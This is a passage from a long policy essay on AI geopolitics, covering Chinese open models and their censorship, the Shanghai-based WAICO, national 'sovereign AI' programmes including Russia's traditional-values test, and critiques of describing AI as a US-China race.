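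Companies publish these models, so they are not quite a gift from China, and Lim and Wen note that their fit with Xi's message is not necessarily by geopolitical design. Xi encouraged open source, but his specific promises for the next five years were 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If 100 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. He did not promise that Moonshot or any other company would keep publishing its best models. A country can keep using a model it already has a copy of, but it has no assurance of getting the next one.

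### Whose norms are they?

China controls what chatbots may say at home and praises openness abroad. This is less hypocritical than it looks, because China claims the right to set rules for AI within its borders and concedes the same right to other countries. Germany could require chatbots not to deny the Holocaust, and Pakistan could require them not to insult Islam, without copying China or each other. Many governments will prefer this position to Altman's claim that there is "no third option", and they can accept it without thinking that Chinese values are better than their own.

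In practice, a right to set national norms belongs to whoever governs the nation. Xi spoke of the cultures of different countries and the dangers they face from outside. His principle might help a Tibetan whose culture an American model misrepresents, but it would not help her if she objected to Beijing's idea of national unity. The Chinese standard forbids ethnic discrimination and requires models to answer questions about ethnic groups. Those are real protections, but the government that might abuse these groups also decides what counts as undermining unity.

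The principle also applies to China's own companies, which may be violating it. If a model trained to protect China's image gives a student in Brazil the same guarded answers it gives users in China, it is applying a Chinese norm in a country that never adopted it.

### Do the rules follow a model abroad?

China's domestic AI rules mostly do not apply to people who run Chinese open models abroad. The Interim Measures cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, whether to people or to other programs, and its requirements do not cover publishing a model's parameters. A company in Nairobi that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for Kenyan customers therefore has no obligations to the Chinese regulator. It can train the model further and change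 what it says about Taiwan. The public-good argument is strongest on this point, because the developer of a closed American model decides how far customers can alter it and can withdraw it altogether.

As with DeepSeek's model, any censorship trained into Moonshot's model remains when someone downloads it. Moonshot presumably wants customers in China too, and a model for them has to pass the test on its unfiltered answers. Moonshot could train a less restricted version for foreigners, but publishing the one it already has is simpler. The Kenyan company can try to train the restrictions out if it knows about them and has the staff and computing power. Many companies that choose a cheap model won't have the time or any particular reason to look for censorship, and how much remains in the downloaded models has to be measured.

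Even where restrictions remain, they probably affect only a few topics, because the political risks on the Chinese list are chiefly about China. They could affect the answers a Kenyan journalist gets about Chinese lending or the status of Taiwan, but they seem unlikely to change the advice a farmer gets about maize. This would give China some influence over what foreigners read about China, which is a concern, but it would not by itself spread a Chinese way of life.

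Open models are meant to give users control, but users in China get less of it. A provider whose service runs on a customer's own device must build in a keyword filter, update the keyword list when the device is online, and keep safety logs that the system can upload or export. A programmer in Chengdu who downloads a model for private use can avoid these requirements, but most people use a provider's app.

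### What the members of the new organisation have agreed to

Xi's alternative to rules written by one power is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

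Russia's government has since also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether the treaty now binds anyone else.

The commitments known so far are light. The ministry's summary describes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, promotes cooperation and steers AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body for communications cooperation among post-Soviet states. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* reports that the agreement sets no conditions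 on political systems or values. None of these accounts mentions a duty to adopt China's content rules, buy Chinese models or refuse American ones.

That makes it easy to join. Pakistan signed, and its technology minister can still seek computing power from other partners. Brazil signed while working on an AI law that resembles the European Union's. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets this as a hedge between Washington and Beijing. No major Western democracy has joined. The count of 38 members therefore shows that many governments want access, training and a say in the rules, but it is little evidence of how many share China's view of what a chatbot may discuss.

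It is too early to know whether WAICO will keep one power from writing the rules. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the treaty's official documents as its depositary. These roles are not suspicious in themselves; the United States, for example, hosts the United Nations. Much will depend on who pays for the staff and how the members vote, and the ministry's summary covers neither.

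Chinese norms are most likely to spread abroad through technical standards. China's test of political content is formally a technical standard, and the Chinese word *ānquán* in its title means both "safety" and "security". If WAICO used that standard as a model for safe AI, other governments could adopt its categories and decide for themselves what counts as subversion or harm to the national image. Some might want to, even without pressure from Beijing. There is no sign yet that WAICO has proposed this.

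Training programmes can also spread norms. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos who study industrial automation and "the Chinese perspective on AI" at a college in Suzhou. An American-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso's capital teaches young people digital skills based on American technology.

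Washington has meanwhile been building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting those supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence, here another name for AI). Asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. The objection to closed groups has some force, because China invites every country to join WAICO, whereas Pax Silica is a coalition of American partners. The objection to ideological division is weaker, because membership of either group would be hard to predict from a country's political values. The declaration's signatories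 include the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, while WAICO includes Brazil and South Africa as well as Russia and Iran.

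## The case for a model in each nation's own language and culture

Most of the countries that might join an American or a Chinese coalition have no prospect of leading in AI. Many of their governments instead want a model of their own, or at least some say over the models their people use. This is usually called *sovereign AI*, a state's control over the models, data or computing it relies on. By mid-2025 Nvidia counted at least 20 countries pursuing it, according to The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*.

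Supporters of national models first argue that foreign models often work badly and cost more in languages they cover thinly. A company in California has little commercial reason to fix this for two million speakers with little money to spend. But its model still reaches them as the default assistant on a phone or in an office program, and few people change a default. The Economist reports that India worries such models will carry foreign assumptions into schools and public services. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin proposed offering Russians devices with Russian AI apps already installed. According to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, he presented this as a wider choice for people whose only installed AI app might otherwise be foreign.

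A foreign supplier can also leave. Microsoft and Oracle suspended their operations in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Gateway House, an Indian think tank, says that more than 550 companies have since moved their technology out. Putin complained that Russia's partners "simply left" and said the country must not go back to a situation where "someone presses a button and everything stops working", in remarks quoted in Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). Few governments expect sanctions on that scale, but a ministry that runs its benefits office on a foreign chatbot still depends on the supplier's prices and on the export rules of the supplier's government.

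### Language, culture and control

Ministers tend to present sovereign AI as a single project, but it combines aims that need different things.

| Aim | What it mostly needs | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a language | Text, recordings, a suitable tokeniser, and speakers to correct mistakes | Any developer, local or foreign |
| Representing a culture | Local books and archives, and local people to judge the answers | Any developer who consults them, though someone must decide whose version of the culture counts |
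| Control by the state | Data centres, chips, engineers, and a copy of the model that nobody can withdraw | The government, or a company under its laws |

A country can achieve one of these without the others. The Russian magazine Expert complains that GigaChat, which works in Russian and belongs to the state-run bank Sberbank, used to draw Winnie-the-Pooh as the yellow Disney bear, although Russians are much more familiar with the bear from a Soviet cartoon.

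Researchers use Denmark's national supercomputer, Gefion, for drug discovery and weather forecasting. Nadia Carlsten, who heads the company that runs it, says that small firms and research institutes are "always at the back of the line" for computing power. This is a good argument for a public computer, but it would hold even if all Danes were satisfied with American chatbots.

### What Nvidia's chief executive says, and what he sells

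Jensen Huang began promoting sovereign AI to governments in late 2023. In February 2024, he told a summit of government leaders in Dubai that a country's own AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history", according to NVIDIA. When the Emirati AI minister asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would start by putting its language and cultural data into its own large language model, which he called "not that costly" and "also not that hard". At Davos in January 2026, he called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource" and told every country to build AI infrastructure. He argued that open models had made this feasible, according to NewKerala's *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026).

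Huang has a great deal to gain, since Nvidia makes about 90 per cent of the AI chips on the open market. The investment bank Jefferies expected governments' projects to bring Nvidia some $200 billion over the coming years. The projects would also make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which are all designing their own chips. ICTworks, a blog about technology in poorer countries, calls sovereign AI "a sales channel" for chips that taxpayers pay for.

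Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a reason to check its claim that countries need their own models, but it doesn't make the claim false. People who don't sell chips have made similar arguments. Ghana's communications minister wants a model that understands Twi, and Jeanneney made much the same case about search engines when Nvidia was still known mainly for video game hardware.

Huang's argument is weaker on infrastructure than on culture. Unlike oil, language data isn't used up, so the same collection of Twi folktales can train both a Ghanaian model and an American one. If Ghana's main problem is that existing models handle Twi badly, it could pay people to record and transcribe the language and publish the results for every developer to use. This would earn Nvidia very little, but it might do more for Twi speakers than a data centre would.

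Whether his claim about cost holds depends on what a country is trying to build. ICTworks points out that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that each training run for GPT-5 reportedly cost $500 million. It dismisses India's $1.25 billion AI programme and Canada's $2 billion strategy as "rounding errors" next to the $690 billion that four American companies were expected to invest in 2026, but those companies are building data centres for customers worldwide. On the blog's own figures, India's budget would pay for two runs on the scale of GPT-5 or a dozen on the scale of GPT-4, if India spent it on nothing else. A large country can afford to train a model, but it would struggle to match the leaders year after year. It would need to match them to offer a general chatbot, because users can switch to the American one, but not to offer a tool that advises on crop diseases.

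The Economist suggests that governments could save money by renting "sovereign clouds" from Amazon or Microsoft, with the data held locally, and building national models on them. It quotes the investor Kevin Xu, who fears that many national projects will turn out "more like a palace than a factory". A rented cloud would probably give researchers cheaper access, and it could keep hospital records inside the country. But it offers little protection if the supplier leaves, as happened to Microsoft's customers in Russia.

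### What four programmes have built

France relies on Mistral, a private company founded in Paris in 2023 that trains its own models. Mistral has formed a consortium with a French state bank, an Emirati state investor and Nvidia to build what its backers call Europe's largest AI campus. Macron's stated fear of an AI trained entirely on English is cultural, but the campus mainly provides computing power, which does not by itself make a model more French. It does give France an alternative supplier, which is valuable if American companies raise their prices or Washington restricts access.

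The Gulf states have spent on a larger scale. Saudi Arabia set up the company Humain in May 2025 to build AI infrastructure, and expects to buy several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best chips over five years. The United Arab Emirates, where the partly state-owned company G42 leads the work, wants to import half a million a year, or one for about every 22 residents. Providing AI in Arabic does not require that many. In 2023 a G42 subsidiary, a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras trained an Arabic-English model called Jais from scratch, with only 13 billion parameters. They had too little Arabic text, a shortage that more chips would not have fixed, so they trained it on more than twice as much English. The chip orders make more sense as a plan to sell computing power when oil revenue falls.

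India has a stronger linguistic case than either, since hundreds of millions of its people speak languages poorly covered online. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a national model. The following month Sarvam released a smaller model adapted from one of Mistral's. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch.

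Training a model from scratch lets Sarvam choose all the text from which the model first learns about the world, and it gives Indian engineers practice they could not get by adapting someone else's work. But an adapted French model can also learn better Tamil, and Mistral can't take it back once it is on Indian servers. The benefits of training from scratch are real, but they do more for culture and long-term independence than for someone who just wants a correct answer in Tamil.

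Switzerland treated its model as a public project. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the parameters, the training code and a way to reconstruct the training data. About 40 per cent of that data is not in English, and it covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. A Kenyan company can use Apertus on the same terms as a Swiss one. Apertus is sovereign AI with very little nationalism, although the Swiss also trained it on Nvidia's chips.

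### Russia's test of traditional values

Russia has put language, culture and state control into one law, after its leaders had complained about foreign models for some time. Putin said in 2023 that Western models reflect norms "to which we object", according to The Moscow Times (2024). In November 2026 he warned that a model trained on foreign values would suggest those values to millions of people, and said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake. He also went beyond keeping foreign norms out, saying that Russia should prove the advantage of its own values as well as preserve its identity, according to Kommersant.

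Russia's parliament passed the country's first AI law in two days in July 2026, and Putin signed it that month. The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, a threshold low enough to include some models that can run on a phone. It creates two kinds of official status. A model counts as "sovereign" only if a Russian company developed all of it. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign components under an open licence. Both kinds must process and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. They must also comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

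Sovereign or national status makes a model's developer eligible for state support, and it may open up a protected market. The government will be able to list uses for which only models with that status are allowed. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the government mainly has state information systems in mind, but the list may grow. The law doesn't otherwise ban foreign models. Systems that already use one on 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

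In November 2026 the digital ministry published draft rules for checking a model's values. A developer would describe the model's design and training to a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as graders, according to the independent channel TV Rain (2026). Interfax reports that if the model passed, the ministry would consult the security agencies before a government commission decided on its status. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

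Under the draft, the test tasks would be updated and published no more than once a year, while China requires providers to refresh their questions every month. Developers could easily prepare for a published test that stays the same for a year by training the model on the approved answers and changing little else. Publication would at least show outsiders what officials mean by traditional values, which the law leaves vague.

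The Association of European Businesses, a lobby group in Moscow, objected to an earlier draft of the law, arguing that "high moral ideals", "strong families" and "the priority of the spiritual over the material" are not legal categories, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s sovereign AI plan and why it may not work*. The clause stayed in the final law, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). A woman might ask a chatbot whether to leave a husband who drinks away their savings. "Strong families" might be a reason to stay, and "high moral ideals" could support either answer. If the institute has a reference answer to such a question, whoever wrote it has decided what these values mean.

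The magazine Expert defends the policy in milder terms. It argues that sovereign AI ranks Russian culture first without hiding foreign ideas. The model could still draw Disney's bear but would draw the Soviet one unless told otherwise, and it would cite Dostoevsky and Tolstoy before foreign thinkers when asked about the meaning of life. The magazine adds, without offering measurements, that American and Chinese models are filtered to national standards in the same way. There is nothing sinister about a Russian model that quotes Tolstoy, and many Russians would probably welcome the Soviet bear as the default.

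Russian officials have wanted more than that. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, attacked Yandex, Russia's main search company, because its assistant Alice wouldn't answer a question about Ukrainian monuments to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Medvedev called Alice's creator "a terrible coward" and hinted that Yandex's managers should be labelled foreign agents. The Kremlin justifies its war partly by calling Ukraine a country full of Nazis, so Medvedev was demanding support for the government's account of the war, which has little to do with inherited culture. Companies that remember this will interpret "traditional values" cautiously, whatever the test tasks contain.

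The test would be cheap. The ministry expects it to cost developers 498 million roubles, about $6 million, over six years, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*. Spread over the 1,490 developers it might affect, that is roughly $4,000 each. The hardware requirement is a bigger obstacle. Every computing cluster behind a national model would need a capacity of at least one exaflop, a quintillion operations a second, and a sovereign model would need four. If the ministry counts operations at the precision usual in training, that means about 1,000 or 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips respectively, which Russia can't legally buy. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs a Russian software company, had already complained in the summer that the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, and the threshold makes her complaint more convincing.

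### National models on foreign foundations

Much of what Russia calls its own AI is built on Chinese models. According to Yandex's documentation, the company started training from the parameters of Qwen, the open model of the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of from random numbers, and this cut the training time roughly tenfold. Tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that all the main Russian models except GigaChat were built on Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The "national" category allows this, which the law firm Denuo says is important because so many businesses already build on Qwen and DeepSeek.

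The developers of Sberbank's GigaChat say that DeepSeek's V3 model "inspired" it, and The Moscow Times' *Russian AI struggles in its own language* (2025) reports that an earlier version was based on DeepSeek's code. A company that copies a published design and trains it on its own text inherits none of the original model's answers, unlike a company that starts from the original model's parameters. This difference supports an industry source's claim to the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would count as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

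ČT24 observes that Russian companies are therefore defending their values with models made under China's rules on core socialist values. In the worst case, a model given the Russian test would already have been trained to pass the Chinese one. The risk depends on which version the Russians used. One of Yandex's starting points was a "base" version of Qwen, which had not been through post-training and so would have missed much of the training that teaches a model what to say about politics. Any filtering of the original training text would still have affected it.

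Russian businesses don't seem to mind where their models come from. On Yandex's own cloud platform, the company's models processed only 54 per cent of all text in the first half of 2026. Qwen and DeepSeek together handled almost 35 per cent, and an open model from OpenAI another 7.5 per cent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These companies are choosing tools for work, often on price, so the figures are weak evidence of what families or schools would prefer. But they do suggest that having a national model isn't enough to displace foreign ones.

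Chips are harder to replace than base models. The number of servers smuggled into Russia has fallen from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can now use network delays to detect chips running in Russia, and then block them. If so, even a government that owns its chips depends on their maker. The state oil company Rosneft warned in 2025 that Russia lacked the computing infrastructure to develop models entirely at home. It also complained of a shortage of Russian-language data, although Russian is one of the best-covered languages on the internet. A government that hopes to train a model from scratch in Ga would face a much worse shortage.

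African governments have been fairly open about their dependence. Kenya's AI policy concedes that relying on foreign companies and organisations may limit its autonomy, and Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among those who helped shape it. South Africa had to withdraw a draft policy because the AI tools used to write it had invented citations. The blog ICTworks says this sums up the whole debate, though a South African model could have invented citations too. It concludes that a poor country has sovereignty only over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and that foreigners own everything underneath. That is a serious objection if the aim is control, but it matters much less for language, because fine-tuning on good local data may give Twi speakers what they need.

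Russia's Sberbank has begun offering to build sovereign models for "friendly" states, trained on local content to reflect their traditions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. A state that bought one might well get better service in its own language. But it would also have a new foreign supplier that could one day leave, unless the contract gave it the model's parameters and provided training for its engineers to change them.

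## The case against describing AI as a race between nations

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, and Putin wants Russia to prove the advantage of its own values. Both treat countries as the competitors. Critics, several of them at the University of Cambridge, think that describing AI as a race between nations is itself dangerous.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of running one. Its argument dates from November 2017, a few months after China announced its plan to lead the world in AI. The risks it considered included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A minister who wrongly believes that a rival is about to finish a powerful system may cancel safety tests even though nobody is racing. Conversely, two armies may compete in secret while their governments talk of cooperation.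 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and the competition between companies for a small pool of researchers, but they also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace adds that people can build AI very fast even when speed is not the best way to serve their own interests. Anyone who says "we must race because the others will" is asking other people to accept serious risks, so they need to show that the incentives reward speed.

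Critics of the race story make three claims, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the story misdescribes China, which can be checked against Chinese plans, budgets and research. The second is that the people who tell the story profit from it, which requires records of contracts, lobbying and investments. The third is that telling the story can make it true. This is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that Chinese decisions changed in response to what Americans said or did. The claims don't depend on each other, since a company can profit from the story even if it describes China accurately, and politicians can repeat a false story without making it true.

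### What is China racing towards?

In most American versions of the story, the race ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) examines the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. But he calls the story of a race towards that point a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His case therefore depends heavily on what China is doing, which could change.

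In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They expected the two countries to keep competing in AI, but thought the Chinese government mainly wanted economic development.

China's official plans mostly support the case against calling AI a race. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that thinks of AI this way wants every factory to have it and has less reason to care who builds the best model.

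The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious and points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". That is a fair reading of the phrase, but a year earlier Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could still write that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and the new wording is a small step towards making it one. Xi had also told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and that officials must master advanced chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes these remarks as battlefield rhetoric, though Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks" in the same speech. None of this amounts to a race for AGI, but Xi plainly wants AI to do more than make factories productive.

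The critics' best evidence may be the lack of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. According to Transformer, a serious state-led attempt would require centralised computing power, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise it. But *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that Beijing has taken central control of where data centres are built and is creating a national network that lets companies use spare capacity in existing ones. This looks more like an effort to cut waste and costs than preparation for one enormous training run, which would work better with the chips close together. It could still make a later change of plan easier.

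If a race requires a government programme, the United States is not clearly in one either, since private companies own most of its large AI data centres and train its leading models. By that standard, it makes more sense to compare companies than countries. One of Trump's AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has also called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

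The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But these companies have much less to spend than the largest American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. According to Chan, Microsoft and its three largest American rivals planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

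Low spending does not by itself show that Chinese companies are not racing, because they may lack the means rather than the interest. Chan blames American chip controls and a shortage of capital. David Feith, who wants to preserve the American lead, argues that the chip shortage is China's weak point in a real race. He cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Judging what Chinese companies want requires knowing how they divide their chips between training more capable models and serving customers, because a company that put most of its scarce chips into training would be racing even on a small budget.

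Anthropic estimates that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. China is therefore hard to dismiss as a competitor, but a company can stay near the front by following. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare describe AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals rapidly copy and distil it. A follower needs less money than a leader, which would help explain how Chinese companies keep up on smaller budgets. Their ability to keep up doesn't show whether they would take the lead if they could.

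Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to it, doubts that making language models larger will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, think a general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. Transformer cites this as evidence that the two countries don't share a goal. But they may disagree only about the method, in which case they could still be racing toward the same goal.

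The evidence supports a narrow version of the critics' claim. There is no public sign of a Chinese state crash programme for AGI, and Chinese companies that want AGI are pursuing it with far less computing power than their American rivals. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, though one on the American scale would be hard to hide. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of them took a similar view in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which accepts that the rhetoric has shifted towards a race but denies that one has begun. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The critics would accept the first, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and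 Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies.

China is competing for users. Osaji says the country prefers cheap, open-weight models that are easy to export, and that by October 2025 more people had adopted Alibaba's Qwen models than any other open-weight family. He puts the price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 for a million units of text, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that definition both countries are racing. The values framing is also about whose models people use. If models spread norms at all, a cheap Chinese model on a million Indonesian phones could spread Chinese norms, whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in AGI.

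### Who gains from the story?

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the race story to promote their policies. The Transformer article, by one of the four, draws on that work. It reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch". Altman's claim was unusually specific, and the case against it does not depend on whether he had something to sell.

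According to the AI Now Institute, describing AI as a race between nations brings American AI companies government support and makes calls for accountability sound like attacks on the national interest. It can also make the companies seem too strategically important to fail. The institute's researchers have found people in industry and national security using this description to argue against rules on competition and data privacy.

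Some companies whose leaders describe AI as a race between nations have won large government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose head speaks in similar terms, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the army might have bought their software anyway. To show that this language helped win the contracts, a researcher would need to find officials who were persuaded by it, or compare similar companies that did and didn't use it.

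Companies' commercial interests also differ. AI Now notes that chip controls closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Anthropic says that America must win and therefore should not sell chips to China, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Commercial interest seems to explain which version of the race a company prefers better than it explains the belief in a race. Because the same premise can support opposite policies, voters need separate evidence about each policy.

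None of this shows that the story is false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recalls that in 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei warned that an American race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He now wants the United States to stay ahead. A cynic would say his company's interests changed his mind, but he could answer that Chinese models have improved enormously since then. One way to test for self-interest is to see whether people with less to gain have reached the same view. A congressional commission on China, for example, recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such people can also be wrong, but owning part of an AI company wouldn't be the reason.

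The critics also have ties to organisations involved in this debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded the RAND Corporation and the Georgetown centre that counted race language in the press, both of which the article says helped to shape Biden's chip controls. It gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funds the organisation where the article's author is a resident journalist. Hashim, a co-author of the paper, is Transformer's editor. The article criticises several of the foundation's beneficiaries, so the funding doesn't seem to have made it less critical of them. Its evidence deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

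### Can telling the story make it true?

Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, and another sees a threat and responds in kind. If Washington announces that it must reach AGI before China and cuts off China's supply of chips, officials in Beijing who had thought AGI was a fantasy have to explain why the Americans take it so seriously. Influence shifts from those who want safety rules to those who want a crash programme. When Beijing then spends more, the Americans who warned of a race can say they were right.

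*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays published by the University of Cambridge in June 2026. Its contributors include two organisers of the 2025 Paris AI summit. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the essays warn that the arms-race framing has power less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows that domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as much as any real need. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns middle powers that they can lose influence if they grow complacent about new technology, which some readers may take as a reason to compete harder.

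Some defence analysts share this worry. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the arms-race narrative misrepresents the risks from AI and creates new ones. The Cairo Review article warns, for example, that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have.

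There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race weakens advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics would predict this, but it is one person's account and doesn't show whether any Chinese decision changed.

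The order of events gives only a little help in judging whether talk of a race is self-fulfilling. American alarm took hold after China published its 2017 plan, so the rivalry was not entirely an American invention. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and banned sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, the month in which Xi urged officials to master chipmaking. This sequence fits the self-fulfilling explanation, but it also fits Anthropic's reply that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before the controls. Records of Chinese officials citing American plans when they argued for AGI spending would be much better evidence.

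Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction between the rhetoric of a race and the race itself applies to chip bans. A ban would give China a reason to build its own chips even if Washington had justified it in neutral language. If actions like this matter most, politicians who stopped saying "race" but kept the controls would change very little. The rhetoric matters more where it makes such actions easier to pass, or persuades Beijing that Washington would settle for nothing less than dominance.

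Describing AI as a race between nations has not ruled out talks either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By September he was confirming that Trump and Xi would discuss AI. Governments that call each other rivals can still negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, though the talks may be harder to start and easier for domestic critics to attack.

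### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Describing AI as a race between nations may also harm people who have nothing to do with either government. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) traces the AI race to thinking in in-groups and out-groups, and says people can turn it into cooperation only by giving up such thinking. By this reasoning, a contest against China can make a researcher with Chinese parents seem to belong to the other side. Suppose two equally good engineers, both born in Toronto, apply to an American AI company. One has Chinese parents and the other has Scottish parents. A manager who has heard for years that China will take the lead in AI by stealing may ask only the first about her loyalties.

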